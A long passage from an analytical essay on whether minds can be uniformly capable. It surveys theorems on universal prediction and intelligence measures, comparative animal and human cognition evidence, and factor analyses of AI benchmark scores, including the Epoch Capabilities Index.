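Another theorem doesn't depend on averages at all. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a computer program could learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers predictors, which are programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. For any predictor p, he builds a sequence by running p and writing down the opposite of each guess:

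xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ)

The predictor p is wrong at every step, however long it has had to learn. The sequence is also computable, since a program only slightly longer than p can generate it by running p and flipping each prediction.

Suppose p predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each digit in the sequence is the opposite of p's prediction. p first predicts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so the pattern repeats. The sequence goes 1, 0, 1, 0 forever and p gets every digit wrong, although a child could spot the pattern. An engineer could add a rule for alternating sequences, but the same method would then produce a different sequence that the new program always gets wrong.

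Random guessing helps the predictor only a little. The program that generates the sequence can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to choose and write that one, so the predictor is right about half the time.

Every computable predictor has a weakness, and so do people if our brains are computable. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), the broader idea that nature produces only computable sequences is hard to evaluate. Even if our brains weren't computable, that alone wouldn't give us an advantage at any particular task.

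The argument doesn't show that a predictor will fail in a domain anyone cares about. Legg constructs the sequence by running a copy of the predictor and making each digit the opposite of its prediction, and diseases and photographs don't do that. An opponent might, so this is an induced failure in its purest form. The argument also doesn't show that people have a general advantage over machines. To predict the sequence that defeats a large AI system, a person would have to work out what the system was about to guess. Both the person and the system could get about half the digits right by tossing a coin.

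A more complex predictor may not share the weakness, either. For every computable sequence, some predictor learns it, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg also proves that a single predictor can learn every sequence whose shortest program is at most n bits long, and that any predictor able to do this must itself be at least about n bits long. A more general predictor therefore has to be more complex, but the sequences it is guaranteed to fail on are also more complex. If a predictor can learn every sequence whose shortest program is at most 1,000 bits long, any sequence it never learns must require a longer program.

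What a predictor can learn depends heavily on its computing time. With unlimited time, one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. By the 300th digit, that allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute. However, this predictor works by running every program up to a certain length, which no real machine could keep up for long. Legg notes that his argument still holds if computing time counts towards complexity, because flipping a predicted digit takes almost no time. A fast predictor can therefore fail to learn a sequence that is nearly as fast to generate.

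### Universal intelligence and the reference machine

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence was that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weigh environments against each other. Legg had already tried to provide one with Marcus Hutter, another AI theorist. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express it as a formula:

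Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description on some fixed computer, the reference machine.

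Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so ten more bits make it count about a thousand times less. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

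The measure penalises narrow machines heavily. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below a very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue gets almost all its reward from chess, which has a small weight in the measure, and it fails in trivial environments where the basic learner does well.

A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence doesn't imply that an agent is equally able at everything. An environment that takes 50 bits to describe can add at most 2⁻⁵⁰ to the total, which is less than a quadrillionth. Judging everyday scenes in photographs would surely take far more than 50 bits to specify, so an agent could fail at it completely and lose almost none of its score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people, whose brains largely specialise in processing information from the human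 senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The same problem made it hard for Legg and Veness to turn the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Even AIXI would lose to specialists on Earth, because it starts out knowing nothing about Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses driving as an example, noting that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in AIXI's car.

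The ranking also depends on the reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how badly the choice of machine can distort it. They describe an environment in which an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and the original mixture of environments 0.1%. In the table below, the scores in the third column are invented, and those in the fourth are calculated from them.

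| Agent | First action leads to | Score on the original machine | Score on the altered machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent | Hell | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Agent that does nothing | Heaven | 0.1 | 0.9991 |

A small change to the machine is enough. Since 0.1% is about 2⁻¹⁰, the altered machine only has to make every original program about ten bits longer. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, ranks as close to the top as you like under some reference machine. AIXI ranks close to the bottom under other reference machines.

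*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts AIXI's dependence on its reference machine with pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors. A predictor sees each digit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent may never see the results of the actions it didn't take. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that leaving some routine leads to zero reward forever, it keeps to the routine as long as the expected rewards aren't too close to zero, and it never finds out that it was wrong.

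Legg and Hutter had already admitted that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

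Leike and Hutter's paper also proves the theorem most relevant to uniformly strong minds, that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one. Any two agents that behave differently must at some point respond differently to the same history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give full reward forever to an agent that acts as the weaker one does and nothing to an agent that acts as the stronger one does. The weaker agent therefore does better in that environment.

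This rules out dominance across the full list of environments, but not across a shorter list such as Russell's "relevant" dimensions. Few people would think such a list should include a lock that opens only in response to a particular mistake.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks the search for a universal scale of intelligence is a mistake. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) applies the no free lunch theorem to people and concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised. We navigate very well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a plane, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, their answers were worse than those from a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

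Chollet also objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that looked up good responses in a large enough table of situations could play any video game without being able to do anything else. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

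He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the test is from the practice. In his set-up, the system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", and only this program is tested. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one whose programs do better is more intelligent.

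Chollet's measure of learning efficiency can reverse a comparison of skill between a person and a machine. Suppose a machine scores 95% on a new game after a million rounds of practice and a person scores 80% after 50 rounds. The machine is more skilled, but the person probably ranks higher on this measure. A machine could even be strong at every task and still learn much less efficiently than people. An employer with plenty of training data might not mind, but the difference would matter a great deal in a new field where data are scarce.

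*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it accepts efficiency as one sign of intelligence. That seems fair. Chollet doesn't claim his definition is the one true one, and he sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit. His definition depends on a chosen range of tasks, so it avoids Leike and Hutter's problem only by making that choice explicit.

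### A finite training budget

The theorems so far apply to finished minds, not to the process of building them. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026), a theoretical preprint, models training as a limited budget that different capabilities share. The mathematical model is similar to Kelly's informal claim that improving a mind in one dimension means giving something up in another.

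Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Shu and Wei estimate how much each step changes each capability, and they divide each capability's change by the sum of the changes to get its share of the step. The budget B is the total length of all the steps. Each capability i has a weight Wᵢ, which is the sum of the step lengths multiplied by its shares, so the weights add up to B. The theorem needs three assumptions:

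- Each capability changes smoothly as the parameters change.
- No step makes any of the capabilities worse, to a first approximation.
- The gain in a capability from each step lies between α and β times the step's length multiplied by the capability's share.

If Gᵢ is the total gain in capability i, then, apart from errors that shrink with the size of the steps,

Gᵢ ≥ αWᵢ and Σ Gᵢ ≤ βB

With a fixed budget, giving one capability more weight therefore lowers the average guaranteed gain of the others. Suppose B is 10, α is 1, β is 3, and there are two capabilities. An equal split guarantees each a gain of at least 5, while a split of 8 and 2 guarantees the second a gain of only 2.

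The actual gains might not follow the guarantees. Under the assumptions, the second capability could gain 5 with the equal split and 6 with the unequal one, if training happens to be more effective with the unequal split. A bigger budget also raises every guarantee if the split stays the same, so the theorem, like Kelly's trade-off, doesn't imply a deficit.

Shared structure can weaken the trade-off or remove it. Shu and Wei compare the directions of parameter change that would improve each capability fastest. Their coupling coefficient is 1 if two capabilities have the same best direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if improving one capability harms the other. The table applies the coefficient to 20 capabilities and a single step of length 1. Each capability gains 1 from a step in its own best direction.

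| Coupling between capabilities | Target of the step | Gain in capability 1 | Gain in each of the other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Capability 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | All 20 equally | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | Capability 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Any of them | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, every capability improves as much as it would have if the step had targeted it alone. Each capability's share of the step is still only 5%, because the shares add up to 100% by definition. The budget can therefore look scarce even when the capabilities aren't competing.

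Shu and Wei also claim a stronger theorem, that concentrating training on some capabilities must produce uneven gains. The proof looks unsound because it uses a lower bound on each gain to conclude that the gains are uneven. For example, training could first spend a length of 2 on one capability, which gains 1.1 per unit, and then a length of 1 on another, which gains 2.2 per unit. Both rates are between 1 and 3, and the first capability has twice the weight, yet both gain 2.2.

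The preprint reports no experiments. Shu and Wei suggest testing the theory by checking whether concentration early in training predicts later unevenness better than model size does. The result would depend partly on how researchers define the capabilities, and Shu and Wei concede there is no unique way to do that.

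## Evidence from animals and from human differences

Shu and Wei's model can't show how much abilities compete in a real mind and how much they improve together. Before AI, animals were the only non-human minds anyone could test, and researchers have found both patterns in them. Some species have an exceptional skill that doesn't carry over to other problems. But individual animals that do well on one test tend to do slightly better on others.

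### Skills that serve one purpose

When a species faces the same problem for many generations, natural selection can favour a module, which is a built-in solution to that problem alone. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for modules and for general intelligence across species. Modules work quickly and need little or no learning, whereas general abilities depend on slow learning and may need a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. The earliest vertebrate minds may therefore have been small sets of modules.

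Modules can be very rigid. For example, a digging wasp measures the hole where it will leave a larva and some prey. If anything interrupts it partway through, it has to start the whole routine again.

Food-caching birds are a more impressive example, because they remember very well where and when they hid food. According to Burkart and colleagues, such adaptations typically don't help with problems they didn't evolve to solve. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues more broadly against assuming that skills cluster in other species as they do in ours.

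The birds show that selection can strengthen one ability and leave others much as they were. Karpathy expects something similar in AI, where developers choose which tasks to reward. But the bird evidence doesn't show that the other abilities had to stay weak, since improving them may have brought these birds little benefit.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Russell's point that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people now looks less secure. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported an experiment that seemed to confirm it. The six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen.

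In the timed test, five numerals such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 tries. The best young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was right about 79% of the time at 210 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough to move one's eyes, and did about as well as with longer exposures. Nine university students and Ayumu's mother, Ai, got worse as the time shortened, and were right on only 20–40% of trials at 210 milliseconds.

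Ayumu had far more practice than the students, though. He had many sessions before the final measurements and then ten test sessions of 50 trials, while each student had a single session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched his accuracy after practising.

Researchers still disagree about longer sequences. Matsuzawa, in *Primate Memory*, argues that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even after extensive practice. In that version, the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one, and people typically spend ten to twenty seconds memorising them. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a timed version online as a game, which about 170 people played. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players averaged within 5% of Ayumu's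 score. With nine numerals, only 75 of 2,347 attempts succeeded.

Both results from the game are hard to interpret. Roberts and Quillinan picked the 66 players because they had high scores on five numerals, and the game was easier than the original because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. But the median player completed only 24 trials, so the failure at nine numerals doesn't show what people could do with Ayumu's years of experience. The evidence supports, at most, an advantage for one young chimpanzee at one narrow task. Comparisons between AI systems and people can go wrong in the same way if a system has trained on similar problems and the people are seeing them for the first time.

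### Apes and young children

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues made a much broader comparison, giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causality, and included finding hidden objects and judging which tools would work. The social tasks covered learning from others, communication, and understanding what others see or intend.

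In Burkart and colleagues' summary of the results, chimpanzees and children did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both kinds of ape. If ability were a single quantity, children who only matched chimpanzees on the physical tasks shouldn't have done much better than them on the social ones.

The choice of two-year-olds as the baseline matters, as the choice of baseline does in evaluating AI. At that age, children perform about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks but differ from them on others. Older children would presumably do better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, so the study doesn't show that chimpanzees match people in general at reasoning about objects.

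Later results with the same tests raise doubts about what the social scores mean. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. In *The lemur baseline*, which adds three species of lemur, the great apes did worse than every other species except mouse lemurs on the scale for understanding other minds. The tasks probably measure, in part, something simpler, such as how readily an animal follows a gaze, though ring-tailed lemurs may in fact understand others better than chimpanzees do. One species may pass a test by reasoning and another by habit, and the same problem arises when researchers give human tests to machines.

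### How closely human abilities go together

The English psychologist Charles Spearman concluded in 1904 that a general intelligence lay behind the positive correlations among people's test scores, and John Carroll later confirmed the pattern in more than 460 data sets. According to Burkart and colleagues, the general factor, or g, typically explains around 40% of the variance in test scores. The rest is specific to groups of similar tests or to single tests. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* derived g from four tests taken by 76,783 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that g explained 38.9% of the variance.

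A figure like 40% is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Many researchers estimate g with the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If every pair of N tests correlates at r, its share of the variance is

share = [1 + (N − 1) · r] / N

If the correlations differ between pairs and r is their average, the share is at least this large. The table shows how much the share depends on N.

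| Number of tests | Share if tests are unrelated | Share if r = 0.185 | Share if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 55% |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 21% | 42% |

A 40% share is therefore much stronger evidence of a common ability across 40 tests than across four. If the Biobank's g is a first principal component, the average correlation between its four tests is at most about 0.185.

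The general factor in humans also predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities do on their own, and it correlates with brain size. But it doesn't have to come from one underlying ability. In a model by van der Maas and colleagues, mental processes start out independent and help each other develop, so people who are good at one gradually get better at the rest. Test scores end up positively correlated even though the model contains no general ability.

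### Weaker correlations in animals

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), the largest collection of animal data, combines 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and finds a low average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). It calls this relatively weak support for general intelligence. If scores are normally distributed, an animal that is above average on one task has about a 56% chance of being above average on another, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated.

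Burkart and colleagues are more favourable, calling the evidence for g in rodents robust because g generally explains 30–40% of the variance. But the standard set of tests for mice has only five tasks, covering things like mazes, smells and learned fear. With five tasks, the formula gives average correlations of at most 0.13 to 0.25 for shares of 30–40%, which is about what the meta-analysis found. The two papers therefore differ mainly in their interpretation of the numbers.

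The better argument for general intelligence in mice comes from outside the factor analysis. Mice with a higher g also did better at two kinds of reasoning: finding an efficient way to search a complex maze and working out by elimination what a new item meant. Training their working memory raised g, largely by improving their attention. In another experiment, 43 mice took 21 extra tests of exploration, movement, stress and similar traits. Exploration was part of the common factor, but fear and physical ability explained little of it, which suggests that the factor doesn't only reflect how frightened or energetic each mouse was.

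The evidence for a general factor is weaker for most other animals. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* tested wild Australian magpies on four tasks, and the first component explained 41% of the variance, similar to the usual human figure. But none of the correlations among the three physical tasks was statistically significant, and the social task didn't fit the factor. The first component would explain 25% of the variance even if the four tasks were unrelated, and chance pushes that share higher in a small sample. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that researchers often report single factors from fewer than 20 animals, even when many of the correlations are below 0.25.

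Even a real correlation between task scores can have a simple explanation other than general ability. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the objection that several tasks in one set may all depend on learning to associate a cue with food. Hungrier animals might also try harder on every task.

Noise, by contrast, makes correlations look too low. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern of correlation even among animal tests that are all supposed to measure inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. If tests of the same ability don't agree, low correlations between different abilities are hard to interpret. A test's reliability is how well its scores correlate when the same animals repeat it. A standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If each test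 had a reliability of 0.5, the average correlation of 0.185 would become 0.37, close to what a large set of human tests would show if a general factor explained 40% of the variance. At a reliability of 0.8, it would be only 0.23. The animal data are therefore compatible with either a moderately strong general factor or a weak one.

### Comparing species

Comparing species is more like comparing different AI systems than comparing mice with one another is. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Deaner and colleagues examined whether some groups of primates have better general cognition than others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* cites the result as support for a common factor across primate genera, which are groups of closely related species. In 2007, Deaner and colleagues reported that overall brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability across non-human primates, better than the encephalization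 quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size.

If larger brains improve many abilities at once, that would count against the idea that strength in one domain must mean weakness in another. But *General Intelligence in Another Primate* warns that correlations across species may have spurious causes and needn't arise from the mechanism behind human g. Related species also share much of their evolutionary history, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

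*A Modular Mind?* separates the two patterns using data on individuals from seven primate species. Overall differences between species explained 17% of the variance in performance. Differences in which domains each species did well in explained another 17%. Spider monkeys, for instance, were far ahead of the other six species in one domain. The remaining 66% was error. If both estimates are right, a species' true abilities in two domains would correlate at about 17 / (17 + 17), or 0.5. A species that is good in one domain would then tend to be good in others, but with many exceptions.

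In a comparison of lemurs with apes and baboons, the apes and baboons had the largest brains and did best on the spatial tasks. The lemurs did about as well as them on the social tasks, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. A larger brain seems to help with some abilities much more than with others.

### Savants

A few people have abilities far more uneven than the usual correlations suggest. In savant syndrome, a person with cognitive impairments has at least one outstanding ability, usually in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, or mechanical and spatial skills. About half of savants are autistic, and 10–30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*. The proportion depends heavily on the definition and age. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically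 Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* reports 27.8% for isolated skills at ages two to five and 78.4% among adolescents and adults.

Calendar calculators are people who can name the weekday of a date such as 31 July 1914. They can just as quickly list the years in which March begins on a Friday. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* describes them as picking up the rules from a limited number of calendars, without an explicit procedure.

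A savant's talent can be narrower than the subject it belongs to. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reports an experiment in which 58 participants (autistic savants, other autistic people and a control group) took a mental arithmetic test. Five of the savants had reported mathematics as one of their special skills, but the savants as a group were neither more accurate nor faster than the others.

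Savants are exceptions to the general factor of intelligence and don't refute it, but they show that a human brain can combine a remarkable ability with impairments in other areas. A very uneven profile therefore doesn't require a different biological design. Schneider's "savant systems" cover far more subjects than a human savant's talent usually does.

### What carries over to artificial minds

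Some limits on animals don't apply to machines. A species can't easily evolve a larger brain without finding more food, and its young have limited time to learn. A company can buy more computing power and use it for many abilities at once. The energy that general intelligence requires may help explain why evolution so often produced specialists, but it's a poor reason to expect AI to be specialized too.

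An animal's score also depends on its senses, its hands or beak, and whether it wants the reward. Software has none of these in the same form, so how strongly scores correlate among animals is a poor estimate of how strongly they correlate among AI systems. AI researchers also cannot treat their systems as wholly independent cases, because language models learn from much of the same human writing and often have similar designs.

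The role of experience probably does carry over to AI. In communities that use tools, chimpanzees automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees in other communities don't. Burkart and colleagues call such learned and automatic skills secondary modules. They look much like built-in ones because both are fast and effortless. An AI system that fails at a task might likewise lack the training rather than the capacity, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

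The animal and human correlations also don't show how even any one mind's abilities are, because g describes a population, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes too. A correlation compares each score with the average for its own test, so a sample in which every mouse was very bad at mazes could give the same correlation as one in which every mouse was excellent at them.

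## Statistics of test scores: do AI abilities rise together?

The methods that psychologists use on people and mice also work on AI systems, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the correlations are much stronger than among people. This is good evidence that the AI abilities researchers test have risen together, but weaker evidence about why.

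### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different units, so researchers standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates.

Principal component analysis starts with the first component, as in the animal studies. It then finds another weighted total of the scores, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Factor analysis instead splits each score into a part that comes from shared abilities and a part specific to the benchmark. With a single general factor, this gives

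xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

In the equation xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ, xᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and gᵢ is the model's general ability. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including noise. If this equation is right, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this picture with the opposite extreme, in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and none of them correlate, and calls that extreme the naive assumption of many leaderboards.

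Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a common one, keeps fewer factors than other rules do. It keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors that random data of the same shape would produce.

Early studies reached different conclusions. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 language models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor among 591 models on 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Zhu (2026) reviews both studies in *One Capability or Many?*, adds one by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and attributes the disagreement partly to the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because several factors can correlate with each other and so share a general factor.

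More recent studies mostly find one dominant dimension. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu's first component explains 79.4% across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons, so the same model can appear several times. The last two studies both use scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

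These shares are far above the human figure of around 40%. If a general factor explained 40% of the variance across 12 human tests, the average correlation between the tests would be at most 0.35, by the formula from the animal studies. For Zhu's 79.4%, the formula gives 0.78, close to the average rank correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data.

In Epoch AI's post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured a lower share of the variance, about half, and had positive weights of similar size on all the main benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used only benchmarks from 2023 or later and estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may explain part of the difference.

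The second component in Epoch AI's data was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer, and negative for video, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as characteristic of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

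Zhu found a similar remainder with a different method. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu used parallel analysis to test whether these four measure something distinct, and found no separate factor for them. Zhu then held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted better than one, but reduced squared error by only 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where a benchmark's total variance is 1. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well, one factor did better than three. Summarizing a model with one number therefore loses some information, but not much for predicting its scores on benchmarks like these.

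### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences among models, a single scale can summarise those differences. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into such a scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index also has to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, because developers stop using old benchmarks once new models score near 100% on them.

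Its equation comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. This makes it possible to connect models with no test in common. As an invented example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1.

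| Invented model | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | Not tested |
| Q | Not tested | 50% |
| R | 88% | 27% |

The equation gives P a capability 10 points above A's difficulty and Q a capability equal to B's difficulty. R's capability is 20 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's, so B is 30 points harder than A. Q is therefore 20 points more capable than P.

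The real index estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, with an uncertainty range for each. It uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about release dates or computing power. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A benchmark's slope strongly affects how fast scores rise. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A sudden improvement on one benchmark may therefore reflect a steep slope more than a sudden change in the model.

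Comparing P with Q through R assumes that R has the same general ability on both tests. If R's developer had trained it specially for benchmark A, B would seem harder, and Q more capable, than they really are. Testing many models on both benchmarks reduces this problem, unless their developers specialised them in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

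Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, and say they used one for simplicity. It predicted scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. This pattern in the errors fits the second component in Epoch AI's later analysis, though the two studies share much of their data.

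The index doesn't include people, and a benchmark's "difficulty" means its difficulty for models. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* (2026) points out that a single index can't measure both people and models, because people do nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

### A perfect correlation and a very non-human profile

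In this invented example, five models take a test of factual recall and a test of judging everyday scenes. The numbers below give each model's distance from the average adult in human standard deviations. The last column gives the standardised scores, which are the same for both tests.

| Model | Factual recall | Judging scenes | Either test, standardised across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | −5.0 | −1.41 |
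| 2 | +3.5 | −4.5 | −0.71 |
| 3 | +4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 4 | +4.5 | −3.5 | +0.71 |
| 5 | +5.0 | −3.0 | +1.41 |

The two abilities correlate perfectly, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. Yet all five models score far above people on one test and far below them on the other, and each has the maximum jaggedness index of 3.

The general factor does not capture this because standardising the scores removes the comparison with people. Adding one average adult, who scores 0 on both tests, to the table changes the correlation from +1 to −0.68.

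A forecaster can still learn from such a factor that the weak ability is rising along with the strong one. If each new model keeps gaining half a standard deviation on both tests, scene judgement will reach the average adult's level six models after Model 5. But the factor doesn't show how far the weak ability has to go, and it doesn't guarantee that the next model will follow the same trend.

### Why the scores rise together

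Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything on a typical benchmark list, so mixing models from different years makes benchmark scores correlate more strongly. Similarly, scores from a mixed group of children and adults would correlate strongly on nearly any set of tests. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, which had a median of 0.73. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025. Rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another when they cover only models from the past year.

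The same page reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but its description of the analysis swaps the two figures. Either way, the gap is small, and benchmarks that seem to test different skills rank models in a similar order.

Release date could produce a fairly large general factor without any other link between abilities. If it explained half of the variance on each of 12 benchmarks and the rest was unrelated across benchmarks, every pair would correlate at 0.5 and the first component would explain 54% of the total variance. Zhu found that release date explains 50.5% of the variance in the main factor. Removing the date's effect from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15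 points and reports the prediction as failed because the drop was 14.9. Release date therefore matters a lot, but abilities still correlate among models released at the same time.

Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) finds that the dominant factor on a public leaderboard seems to be mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This model predicts results on new benchmarks better than a rival based on size and principal components.

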